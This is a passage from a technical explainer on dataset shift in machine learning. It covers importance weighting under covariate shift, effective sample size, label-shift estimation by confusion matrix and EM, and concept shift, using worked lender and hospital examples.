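The unknown w now appears only in the constant, so two samples of inputs are enough to fit ŵ. A related method, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, chooses ŵ to make ŵ(x) p_A(x) as close as possible to p_B(x) by a different measure of distance.

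The third approach trains a domain classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) mix inputs from the two sources in equal proportions, label the training inputs −1 and the deployment inputs +1, and fit a score φ(x) by logistic regression. The odds that an input x in the mixture came from deployment are p_B(x) / p_A(x), which is the importance weight. The ideal score is the logarithm of these odds, so the estimated weight is exp(φ(x)). If the classifier gives an input an 80% chance of coming from deployment, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

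This only works if the domain classifier's probabilities are accurate. It is not enough for the classifier to identify the more likely source. If the right probability is 0.9 and it gives 0.99, the weight is 99 instead of 9. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give the same warning for sample selection bias, where a classifier can predict selection and the weight is proportional to 1 / P(s = 1 | x). They point out that naive Bayes and boosting classifiers often push probabilities towards 0 or 1. In their theoretical analysis, Jiao and colleagues limit the effect of such errors by capping the score, which also caps the weights.

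### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Weights can also help in choosing between models. In ordinary k-fold cross-validation, the modeller splits the training data into k parts and tests on each part a model trained on the others. The average test loss estimates the error on the training distribution, so under covariate shift it may favour the wrong model. The lender would find an error of 30% for flagging the young and 38% for flagging the old, and would choose to flag the young, which does worse on new applicants.

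Importance-weighted cross-validation, which Sugiyama and colleagues proposed in 2007, multiplies each held-out loss by the importance weight. With F₁, …, F_k as the parts and ℓ as the loss, the estimate is

(1/k) Σⱼ (1/|Fⱼ|) Σ_{i ∈ Fⱼ} w(xᵢ) ℓ(yᵢ, ŷᵢ).

For the lender, the two errors become 38% and 30%, which reverses the choice. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe the estimate as nearly unbiased, meaning its bias disappears as the sample grows. If each part contains a single example, the estimate is exactly unbiased for a model trained on one fewer example.

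These guarantees assume that the weights are correct and that P(y|x) is unchanged. The weights cannot be used to test the second assumption. In the 2012 example, the estimated accuracy of the old boundary would be 94.3% whether the true accuracy was 94.3% or 87.2%.

### The cost in effective sample size

A weighted average relies mainly on the examples with large weights, so it is less precise than an ordinary average of the same number of examples. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, measure this by the usable fraction of the sample:

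effective fraction = (Σ wᵢ)² / (n Σ wᵢ²).

The fraction equals 1 when all weights are the same. For 1,000 of the lender's training records, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,920, so the fraction is 34%. The weighted records are about as informative as 340 unweighted ones.

As the sample grows, the fraction approaches 1 / E_A[w²]. There is a simple formula if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 whose mean moves from 0 to δ. The weight is then w(x) = exp(δx − δ²/2), and

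E_A[w²] = E_B[w] = exp(−δ²/2) E_B[exp(δx)] = exp(δ²).

The effective fraction is therefore exp(−δ²). When several independent features shift, their fractions multiply.

| Shift in the mean | Effective fraction | Out of 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| One feature by 0.5 | 78% | 7,788 |
| One feature by 1 | 37% | 3,679 |
| One feature by 2 | 1.8% | 183 |
| One feature by 3 | 0.012% | 1 |
| Ten features by 0.5 each | 8% | 821 |

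Bayram and Ahmed moved one feature by 3 in some of their experiments. Full weighting would have reduced their 20,000 training points to the equivalent of two or three, yet unweighted random forests lost at most about 2% in two dimensions. When a flexible model already fits well, weighting could easily do more harm than the shift.

A change in spread can be worse still. If the variance of a Gaussian more than doubles, the average of w² is infinite, and the effective fraction falls towards zero as the dataset grows. Bayram and Ahmed quadrupled the variance in one setting. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) develops estimators for unbounded weights, but even the true weights can leave too few effective examples.

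Irrelevant features also make weighting less effective. In a simulation, Maia Polo and Vicente made the output depend on only one feature, shifted all the features and trained decision trees with the true weights. Even with a million examples, the trees' errors grew as the number of features increased. On ten real data sets, selecting relevant features and then estimating weights consistently did better than using the true weights with all the features. The set-up favoured feature selection, though, because Maia Polo and Vicente had added features of pure noise to most of the data sets, created shifts with an effective fraction below 1%, and kept only the 75 of 7,200 simulations in which trees trained on deployment data had the greatest advantage.

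Jiao and colleagues calculate exactly how much irrelevant features increase the excess loss in a simple case. The training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, only one feature affects the label, and each feature j shifts with a strength τⱼ between −1 and 1. The model predicts a single constant. When the weights are computed from all the features, each irrelevant feature multiplies the leading term of the excess loss by 1 + τⱼ²/3, which is also the factor by which it reduces the effective sample size. Ten irrelevant features with τⱼ close to 1 would multiply that term by nearly 18. Without weights, the constant converges to the wrong value if the relevant feature has shifted. It is better to compute the weights from the relevant feature alone. That feature may itself shift, so this differs from looking for features whose distribution doesn't change.

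A simpler compromise is to raise each weight to a power λ between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). In the Gaussian example the effective fraction becomes exp(−λ²δ²), so for a shift of 2, λ = ½ raises it from 1.8% to 37%. This adds bias, because the weighted data now resemble a distribution with its mean at 1 instead of 2. Modellers usually choose λ by importance-weighted cross-validation or by Shimodaira's version of the Akaike information criterion, a formula that trades fit against variance. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) argues that picking one value ignores uncertainty about how much to correct, and proposes averaging models instead.

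### Weights in deep neural networks

Large neural networks can usually fit every training example, even mislabelled ones, so training them doesn't require the compromise that the lender's rule did. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights still matter for such networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. These were weights on classes, as for prior probability shift, but the explanation below also applies to weights on inputs.

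Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data the effect had almost disappeared. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure uses majority votes of nine networks, which removes some of the randomness, so the comparison is slightly uneven. The effect also faded in BERT, a language model that Byrd and Lipton trained to recognise paraphrases, but this took more than 100 passes, and users normally train it for three or four.

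Byrd and Lipton found that the weights still made little difference when they flipped 5% of the training labels. They flipped the labels to address the objection that weights should not change the best label anyway, because a photograph of a cat is never a dog. With 5% of the labels flipped, any weight ratio above 19 to 1 should change the best decision, because the flipped labels can then outweigh the other 95%.

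The cause lies in the loss function. Let z be the margin by which a network favours the right label. For large z, the usual cross-entropy loss is close to exp(−z), and a weight v turns it into

v exp(−z) = exp(−(z − ln v)).

Giving an example a weight of v acts like subtracting ln v from its margin, and this deduction is only 5.5 for a weight of 256. Once a network has separated the classes, further training lowers the loss by increasing all the margins, so a fixed deduction matters less and less. In a linear model, the boundary converges to the one as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. A weight of 3 has the same effect as adding two copies of an example, which does not move that boundary.

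Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, partly restored the influence of the importance weights. The strength of the correction then depends on the size of the penalty, which has nothing to do with the shift. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also partly restored the weights' influence, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Discarding examples of one class did change the networks' predictions, so Byrd and Lipton suggest it as an alternative to weighting when data are plentiful.

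Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, supported this explanation by proving that, for linear models and separable data, weights affect how fast the boundary converges but not where it ends up. Convergence is very slow. Their bound on the remaining distance after t steps is proportional to 1/log t, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps. Weights can therefore still affect the boundary throughout any realistic length of training. If the model cannot separate the data, the weights also influence the final boundary, as in the lender's case.

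Wang and colleagues instead replaced the exponential tail of the loss with one that falls like 1/z^α, where z is the margin. Since v/z^α = 1/(z/v^(1/α))^α, a weight v now divides the margin by a constant factor, and its effect does not fade as the margins grow. In experiments on two image data sets, their weighted loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. In their theoretical example, however, the weight that works is not the importance weight. If one class is τ times as common as the other in training and the two are equally common in deployment, the standard weight for the rare class is τ, but their proof with α = 1 uses a weight of about τ³. The modeller can therefore no longer get the right weight directly from the two distributions.

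Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why weights help early in training. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150 and the rare digits from each other only at step 183. With weights, it learned all these distinctions by about step 70. In a simplified model of the network, they prove that suitable weights make it learn common and rare classes at similar speeds, although the weights do not change the end point of training.

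These results do not establish when to stop training, and Byrd and Lipton ask for a principled way to choose. Importance-weighted validation is a natural candidate. It applies the weights to losses on held-out examples after training, so their effect does not fade in the same way. Errors in the estimated weights or a small effective sample size can still make it unreliable.

To test weights on inputs, Jiao and colleagues first trained a network to extract features relevant to the label, then estimated the weights, and finally trained a small classifier on the features using tempered weights (λ at most 1). The table compares accuracy in deployment for weights estimated from the learned features, weights estimated from the raw inputs, and no weights. All three versions classify from the learned features.

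| Data set | Weights from learned features | Weights from raw inputs | No weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (simulated) | 97.0% | 96.4% | 95.2% |
| Moon (simulated) | 91.1% | 81.6% | 84.8% |
| Blood | 74.4% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Breast cancer | 92.2% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| Haberman | 70.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Office-Caltech (photographs) | 68.9% | 67.2% | 66.7% |

Weights from the learned features performed best on all six data sets. Weights from the raw inputs helped on three, made no difference on two and hurt on one, which fits the theory that irrelevant features add noise. Some of the differences may be tiny in absolute terms. For instance, the breast-cancer figures are consistent with 59 and 58 correct answers out of 64.

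The advantage largely disappeared when the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Jiao and colleagues then trained on three of the four Office-Caltech sources and tested on the fourth. Ordinary training with no correction beat their method by 10 to 17 points on three of the four targets, and their method won by 8.5 points on the other. They note that P(y|x) may differ between these sources, so the test may involve more than covariate shift. Still, a weighting method applied to a pretrained network has to beat ordinary training to be worth using.

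## Prior probability shift: the classes become more or less common

In prior probability shift, which many later papers call "label shift", P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues restrict the category to Y→X problems, but the results below require only that P(x|y) stay fixed.

### Accuracy as an average of recalls

The recall of a class is the share of its members that the classifier labels correctly, r(y) = P(f(x) = y | y). Accuracy is the average of the recalls, weighted by how common each class is:

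accuracy = Σ P(y) r(y).

For a fixed classifier, the recall of a class depends only on P(x|y), so prior probability shift changes none of the recalls. Accuracy therefore changes by

Σ [P_B(y) − P_A(y)] r(y).

The differences in frequency add up to zero, so accuracy can change only if the recalls differ.

Suppose a screening test has a recall of 99% on healthy people and 80% on sick people. When 5% of patients are sick, its accuracy is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.80, or 98.05%. If an outbreak raises the share of sick patients to 50%, accuracy falls to 89.5%, although the test recognises both groups as well as before. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, point out that accuracy under this kind of shift cannot fall below the lowest recall of any class. The screening test would reach that limit, 80%, if every patient were sick.

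A better decision rule can sometimes recover part of the lost accuracy. Hospital A's rule calls only dense images pneumonia, and it correctly classifies 62% of patients with pneumonia and 97% of the others. When the epidemic doubles the share of patients with pneumonia from 29% to 58%, the rule's accuracy falls from 87% to 76.8%. Calling hazy images pneumonia as well would raise accuracy to 85.7%, the best possible figure for these patients. A new rule could therefore recover 8.9 of the 10.2 points lost.

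### A gap without a fall

Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example meant to show how prior probability shift harms a classifier. As in their covariate-shift example, classes 0 and 1 are equally common in training and follow Gaussian distributions with means −1.5 and 1.5 and variance 0.5. In deployment, the two Gaussians stay the same, but class 1 makes up 80% of cases.

The best boundary in training is 0, where both classes have a recall of 98.3%. Accuracy therefore stays at 98.3% in deployment, whatever the mix of the two classes.

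The shift does harm because the old boundary is no longer the best one. The log-odds of class 1 were 6x in training, and the new class frequencies add ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, so the best boundary moves to −1.39/6, or about −0.23. At that boundary, recall is 99.3% for class 1 and 96.4% for class 0, and accuracy is 98.7%. The old boundary is 0.4 points less accurate, a gap that someone who monitored only accuracy would not notice.

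The gap is small because few inputs lie near the boundary. If the variance were 2 instead of 0.5, accuracy would stay at 85.6%, but the best possible accuracy would rise to 89.7%.

Equal recalls are useful when the new class frequencies are unknown, because they guarantee the same accuracy for every mix of classes. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, mention a general version, the min-max criterion, which uses the rule that would be best under the least favourable class frequencies. In the Gaussian example, that rule puts the boundary at 0.

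### Correcting the predicted probabilities

If the new class frequencies are known, it is possible to correct a classifier's predicted probabilities, or scores, without retraining it. Saerens and colleagues derive the correction by writing Bayes' rule for both distributions:

P_A(y|x) = P(x|y) P_A(y) / P_A(x)

P_B(y|x) = P(x|y) P_B(y) / P_B(x).

P(x|y) is the same in both lines, so dividing the second by the first eliminates it:

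P_B(y|x) = P_A(y|x) × [P_B(y) / P_A(y)] × [P_A(x) / P_B(x)].

The last factor is the same for every class, and the probabilities must add up to 1. It is therefore enough to multiply each old probability by the ratio of new to old class frequency, w(y) = P_B(y) / P_A(y), and rescale:

P_B(y|x) = w(y) P_A(y|x) / Σ w(y′) P_A(y′|x).

Suppose the screening test gives a patient a 0.30 probability of being sick. In the outbreak, w is 0.50/0.05 = 10 for the sick and 0.50/0.95 = 0.526 for the healthy. Multiplying each probability by its w gives 0.30 × 10 = 3 and 0.70 × 0.526 = 0.368, so the corrected probability of being sick is 3/(3 + 0.368), or about 0.89. An old score of 0.05 becomes 0.50, so the correction has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.05. With two classes, the correction never changes the order of the patients' scores, so the AUC stays the same.

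The new frequencies sometimes come from records. Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021), in *Shift Happens*, describe a country with records of how common each subtype of a disease is but no measurements of the markers that the classifier uses. Their method adjusts the scores until the average score for each class equals its known frequency. If the frequencies are exact, this reduces the loss on the data they describe, whatever the type of shift. The guarantee covers losses computed from predicted probabilities, such as squared error, but not the number of wrong labels, and each loss needs its own adjustment. In experiments with approximate frequencies, the adjustment still usually helped.

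Another option is to retrain the classifier with each training example weighted by w(y). Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) do this in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. However, Byrd and Lipton found that such weights can lose most of their effect when deep networks are trained for a long time. Correcting the scores avoids this problem.

### Estimating the frequencies from a confusion matrix

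Often nobody knows the new class frequencies, and counting the classifier's predictions gives a wrong estimate of them. When half the patients are sick, the screening test flags 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 40.5% of all patients.

The same equation can be solved for the unknown frequency. Let p be the share of patients who are sick, q the share whom the test flags, t its recall on the sick and u its false alarm rate. Then

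q = t p + u (1 − p), so p = (q − u) / (t − u).

For the screening test, p = (0.405 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.5. Estimating t and u takes labelled data from the training distribution, but estimating q takes only unlabelled data from deployment. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a forerunner of this method in 1966.

With more than two classes, the method has four steps:

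1. Run the classifier on held-out labelled cases and record the confusion matrix C, whose entry C_ij is the share of class j that the classifier labels i.
2. Run it on the unlabelled deployment cases and record the share q_i that gets each label i.
3. Solve the linear equations C p = q for the class frequencies p.
4. Replace any negative frequencies, which can arise from sampling noise, with zero.

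The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, as long as C is invertible and P(x|y) is fixed. But a weak classifier makes the estimate less precise, because the formula divides any error in q by t − u. With 1,000 deployment patients, the standard error of q is about 1.6 percentage points, which adds 2 points to the standard error of p. If the test flagged 55% of the sick and 45% of the healthy, that contribution would be 16 points.

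A shortage of labelled cases can matter even more. A held-out set of 1,000 patients from before the outbreak contains only about 50 sick ones, so the estimate of t has a standard error of 5.7 points. This adds an error of about 3.6 points to p. Lipton and colleagues prove a general bound that reflects both problems. With n labelled cases, m deployment cases and k classes, the squared error of the estimated ratios w is, with high probability, at most

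(c/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m),

where c is a constant. The quantity σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of joint probabilities P(prediction, label) in training, and it is zero when the classifier cannot tell some of the classes apart. The term ‖w‖² is large when a class that was rare in training becomes common. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend equal numbers of each class in the training set where there is a choice.

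### Estimating the frequencies by expectation-maximisation

Saerens and colleagues estimate the frequencies from the scores instead of the predicted labels. If they knew the new class frequencies, they could correct the scores, and if they had the corrected scores, their average would give the new frequencies. The expectation-maximisation (EM) procedure alternates between the two:

1. Start with the class frequencies in training.
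2. Correct every deployment score using the current frequencies.
3. Average the corrected scores for each class to get new frequencies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the frequencies stop changing.

During hospital A's epidemic, 39.7% of images are clear, 23.1% hazy and 37.2% dense. The old pneumonia scores for these images are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.90, so the average score over all images is 44.7%, compared with 29% in training. If the hospital corrects the scores with this figure and averages again, it gets 52.1%. Further rounds give 55.3%, 56.8% and 57.5%, converging to the true figure of 58%. The confusion matrix gives the same answer in one step: (0.372 − 0.028) / (0.621 − 0.028) = 0.58.

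The procedure looks for the frequencies p that make the deployment inputs most probable. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of that probability is

Σₖ log Σ_y p(y) P_A(y|xₖ) / P_A(y).

Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might get stuck at a local maximum. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that this cannot happen. The log-likelihood is a sum of logarithms of linear functions of p, so it is concave and every local maximum is a global one.

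### When the assumptions fail

Both estimators require every class in deployment to occur in the training data and P(x|y) to stay fixed. Suppose the outbreak includes many mild cases, which lower the screening test's recall from 0.80 to 0.60. The test then flags 30.5% of patients, and the formula estimates that 37% are sick when the true figure is 50%.

The two methods can also fail in different ways. At hospital B, the mix of images changed while P(y|x) stayed the same, and 39.5% of patients have pneumonia. The share of dense images is the same as at hospital A, so the confusion matrix gives 29%, as if nothing had changed. EM gives 59% because it attributes the extra hazy images to extra pneumonia. If the hospital corrected its scores with the EM estimate, it would start classifying hazy images as pneumonia, and accuracy would fall from 76.5% to 66.5%. The average of the uncorrected scores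 is exactly 39.5%, the true rate. With large samples, disagreement between the estimators means that some assumption has failed, but agreement does not prove that all of them hold.

The confusion matrix must also be invertible. With two classes, the method fails when the classifier flags sick and healthy patients at the same rate, because t − u is then zero. With more classes, the problem is often a rare class that the classifier never predicts, which leaves a row of zeros in the matrix. Lipton and colleagues suggest using average scores instead of counts of predicted labels, since a class that never gets the highest score may still get higher scores on its own members than on others. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) calls the version with scores soft and the version with counts hard. Another option is to merge classes that the classifier cannot separate. The modeller can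 then estimate only their combined frequency, but can still estimate the other classes individually.

EM instead needs calibrated scores, meaning that, for example, 30% of the patients with a score of 0.30 are sick. Neural networks are often overconfident, with scores too close to 0 or 1. In the extreme case, if the screening test gave only scores of 0 and 1, correcting them would change nothing, and EM would stop at the raw count of 40.5%. A confusion matrix would still give the right frequency of 50%, but using that frequency to correct the scores would not change them either. Alexandari and colleagues report that correcting uncalibrated scores with ratios from a confusion matrix can even lower accuracy.

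Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides a network's raw outputs by a single number before converting them to probabilities. The modeller chooses this number to fit held-out labelled data. Alexandari and colleagues found that after temperature scaling, the average predicted probability for a class could still be well above or below the class's true frequency. They therefore added a separate constant for each class, a method they call bias-corrected temperature scaling. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier as well as its own constant.

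Alexandari and colleagues also changed the training frequencies that EM uses, from each class's share of the labels to the classifier's average score for that class. If the two differ, starting from the label shares can make EM estimate a shift where there is none. They prove that, in large samples with no shift, EM returns the frequencies it started from only if these are the average scores.

### How well the methods work

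Saerens and colleagues tested both estimators on three medical data sets. They trained small neural networks on 50 cases from each of two classes, then tested them on data in which one class made up 20% of cases. For each data set, the table shows the average accuracy of 100 networks.

| Data set | No correction | EM | Confusion matrix | True frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 67.4% | 76.3% | 74.4% | 78.3% |
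| Breast cancer | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 68.0% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 79.1% |

EM estimated the frequency of the rarer class at between 18% and 25%, while the confusion matrix method estimated it at between 22% and 31%. The choice of estimator made little difference to accuracy, except on the diabetes data.

The gains of eight or nine points on two of the data sets are less impressive than they look, because always naming the more common class would be right 80% of the time, which is higher than every figure in the table for diabetes and liver disorders. Calibrated scores, corrected with the true frequencies, would do at least that well apart from chance variation, so the networks' scores must have been poorly calibrated. This is unsurprising after training on 100 cases.

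On simulated data with 1,000 training cases, the correction worked better. When one class fell from 50% to 10% of cases, EM raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true frequencies. When the frequencies had not changed, EM lowered accuracy slightly, from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend testing for a change in frequencies before correcting. Latinne and colleagues (2001), the same team, used EM to label maps from remote-sensing data, where it raised the classification rate of a simple logistic regression model by 5.8%.

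Alexandari and colleagues compared the estimators on larger networks. In one test, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and drew new class frequencies at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls the size of the shift. With α = 0.1, the shift is severe and a few classes usually dominate. The table shows the median squared error of the estimated ratios w, multiplied by 1,000, for this shift and 8,000 labelled held-out cases. The confusion-matrix method is a 2019 version that uses average scores and adds a penalty to limit the effect of noise.

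| Calibration | EM | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.95 | 0.90 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.93 | 0.90 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Vector scaling | 0.20 | 0.91 |

Without calibration, EM's error was almost nine times that of the confusion-matrix method. When calibration included a correction for each class, EM's error fell to less than a quarter of the other method's. Calibration hardly affected the confusion-matrix method. Under a mild shift (α = 10), the two methods were about equally accurate when calibration included the correction for each class.

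In the same paper, Alexandari and colleagues also tested EM on photographs of the retina, graded from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe diabetic retinopathy). In the original data, 73% of the images showed healthy retinas. They resampled the test images to change this share to 50% or 90%, keeping the four disease grades in the same proportions to one another. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy EM added after calibration with 1,500 labelled images.

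| Calibration | 50% healthy | 90% healthy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Vector scaling | 4.6 | 3.7 |

With 500 labelled images, bias-corrected temperature scaling still gave gains of 3.8 and 3.6 points. A hospital could therefore benefit from a fairly small calibration set, if the disease looks the same in its patients as in the training data.

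Zhang and colleagues propose a newer estimator, LEIP. It first counts the predicted labels of the deployment cases with the most confident predictions. It then takes the remaining cases one at a time, in order of confidence, corrects each one's scores using the class frequencies counted so far, and adds the resulting label to the count. Finally, it uses the updated frequencies to correct the scores of all the cases and recounts their labels. Only the top label has to be right after correction, so LEIP can tolerate some score errors that would affect EM.

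On CIFAR-10 with α = 1, 2,500 labelled cases and bias-corrected temperature scaling, the mean squared error (again multiplied by 1,000) was 0.57 for LEIP, 1.23 for EM and 1.47 for the confusion matrix. But on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, EM was more accurate than LEIP in all nine settings with ordinary temperature scaling.

LEIP counts top labels, so it also gets the class frequencies wrong when many inputs are ambiguous, even if the scores are perfect. This error is unlikely to show up on these data sets, because few of their images are truly ambiguous. If hospital A applied LEIP to its own patients before the epidemic, it would get a pneumonia rate of 20% instead of 29%, because only dense images get the label "pneumonia".

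Better estimates of the class frequencies did not always improve classification much. Zhang and colleagues found that correcting the scores raised accuracy slightly for α = 0.1 and made no significant difference for milder shifts. Alexandari and colleagues, using different networks, had found gains on CIFAR-10 of about 5.8 points for α = 0.1 and 2.1 points for α = 1.

Zhang and colleagues also found that when α = 0.1, the correction significantly lowered average recall, which gives every class equal weight. They take this as evidence that current corrections are unreliable. But a correction that maximises accuracy can be expected to lower average recall somewhat, because it favours the classes that have become common. In the Gaussian example, moving the boundary to −0.23 raises accuracy from 98.3% to 98.7% but lowers average recall from 98.3% to 97.8%. The best rule for average recall picks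 the class with the highest P(x|y), or equivalently the highest P_A(y|x) / P_A(y). This rule does not depend on the new class frequencies, so someone who cares equally about all classes does not need to estimate them.

### When the classes also change internally

In most of these experiments, the researchers created the shift by resampling cases according to their class, which keeps P(x|y) fixed. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, also tested six ways of estimating class frequencies, including EM and the confusion matrix, under other kinds of shift. Many methods that work well under prior probability shift did not work well under the others, and no method worked well under every type.

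Unlabelled data cannot determine the new class frequencies without some assumption about what stays the same, but that assumption can be weaker than a fixed P(x|y). Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, discusses sparse joint shift, in which P(x|y) may change, but only through a few features. If the only such feature is age, patients of the same age and diagnosis have the same distribution of X-rays as before, while the age mix and the disease rate at each age can both change.

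The confusion-matrix method then works if the modeller applies it separately to each age group. Suppose the screening test has a recall of 0.90 on young sick patients and 0.70 on old ones, with a false alarm rate of 0.01 in both groups. In training, half the sick patients were young, so the overall recall was 0.80. In deployment there are 500 young patients, of whom 100 are sick, and 500 old ones, of whom 400 are sick. The test flags 18.8% of the young and 56.2% of the old, or 37.5% of all patients. Applying the method to all patients together gives a disease rate of 46%. Applying it to each group gives 20% for the young and 80% for the old, which average to the correct 50%. However, each group has fewer cases, and the modeller must know which features to group by.

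*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes a method for cases where the groups are unknown. It assumes that each class consists of several hidden subclasses and that only their frequencies change. An algorithm uses unlabelled deployment data to adapt the classifier's scores without retraining it. The assumption fits Fawcett and Flach's example of phone fraud, where one type of fraudster becomes more active. It would not cover a new type of fraudster who was absent from the training data.

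## Concept shift: the same input comes to mean something else

In concept shift, the link between inputs and labels changes. In an X→Y problem, this means that P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. The corrections for covariate shift and prior probability shift rely on part of this link staying fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift the hardest of the shifts that researchers had tackled by 2012.

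### A threshold becomes a band

Their numerical example starts from the same training distribution as their first covariate-shift example. The inputs form two equal Gaussian clusters around −2 and 2, with variance 0.5, and

P_A(y=1|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x/0.2)),

so class 1 means roughly "x above 0". In deployment the inputs have the same distribution, but

P_B(y=1|x) = 1 / [(1 + exp(−(2 + x)/0.2)) × (1 + exp(−(2 − x)/0.2))].

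The first bracket is large when x is well below −2, and the second is large when x is well above 2. Class 1 now means roughly that x is between −2 and 2.

| Input | Chance of class 1 in training | Chance of class 1 in deployment | Old classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0% | 0.7% | 0 |
| −1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0 |
| 1 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 1 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.7% | 1 |

A classifier with its boundary at 0 gets 99.5% accuracy in training and exactly 50% in deployment. The inputs x and −x are equally common, and in deployment they have the same probability g of belonging to class 1. The classifier labels one of them 1 and the other 0, so it is right with probability g on one and 1 − g on the other, which averages to 50%.

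A new classifier could recover 35.7 of the 49.5 points lost. The best new rule, which assigns class 1 to inputs between −2 and 2, has an accuracy of 85.7%. Recovering the other 13.8 points would require a more informative input, because the two clusters of inputs now sit at the edges of that range, where the two labels are almost equally likely.

Class 1 makes up half of all cases before and after the change. Someone who monitored the inputs and labels separately would therefore see nothing unusual, and no one could detect the change from unlabelled inputs alone.

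In general, with P(x) fixed, the change in error is the average change in the classifier's chance of a mistake at each input:

R_B(f) − R_A(f) = ∫ p(x) [e_B(x) − e_A(x)] dx.

Concept shift can also raise accuracy, because the error falls wherever the classifier's chosen label becomes more probable. A gap between the old rule and the best new one opens only where a different label becomes the most probable. In hospital A, 20% of images are hazy and 40% of those show pneumonia, so the old rule labels hazy images as not pneumonia. If that 40% rose to 48%, accuracy would fall by 1.6 points, but the old rule would still be the best. If it rose to 60%, accuracy would fall by four points, and the hospital could recover all four by labeling hazy images as pneumonia.

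### Concept shift and conditional shift

Real changes rarely leave P(x) exactly the same, so most later studies measure conditional shift, often written "Y|X shift", which is any change in P(y|x). The band example is both a concept shift and a conditional shift. The shift from hospital A to hospital C, where haze usually does mean pneumonia, is a conditional shift but not a concept shift, because the mix of images also differs. Most prior probability shifts, such as hospital A's epidemic, are conditional shifts too.

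In Y→X problems, the 2012 definition of concept shift can apply even when no input has changed its meaning. Suppose hospital D sees 700 clear images, 30 hazy ones and 270 dense ones per 1,000 patients, and each kind shows pneumonia as often as in hospital A. The pneumonia rate is 29% in both hospitals, but 4% of pneumonia patients in hospital D have hazy images, compared with 28% in hospital A. P(y) is the same and P(x|y) is different, which is concept shift if the disease causes the image. But P(y|x) is also the same, so hospital A's rule is still the best one, and its accuracy rises from 87% in hospital A to 92.6% in hospital D.

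### Definitions, behaviour and unrecorded variables

A changed definition is the simplest cause of conditional shift. If hospital A's doctors begin to count milder infections as pneumonia, an image that used to be labeled "no pneumonia" may now be labeled "pneumonia". The statistician David Hand's definition, one of the earlier ones that Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected, mentions only "changes to the definitions of the classes". In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) add another cause, differences in measurement error, which can change the apparent link between inputs and labels even when the patients are the same.

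People's behaviour can also change. Feng and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital soon after discharge. If a hospital schedules extra follow-up visits for heart-failure patients who also have kidney failure, their risk of readmission will differ from that of patients with the same diagnoses elsewhere.

Sometimes the behaviour is a response to the model. Suppose the readmission model flags 200 patients, each with a 60% risk, and nurses then telephone them regularly, which halves the risk. The number of correct flags would fall from about 120 to about 60 because the hospital used the model well. If the hospital retrained the model on the new records, it would rate these patients as low-risk. The nurses might then stop calling, and the risk would return to 60%. The hospital could avoid this mistake by recording who received calls and using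 that as an input.

The remaining source is a variable that nobody recorded. Let c be such a variable. Then

P(y|x) = Σ_c P(c|x) P(y|x, c).

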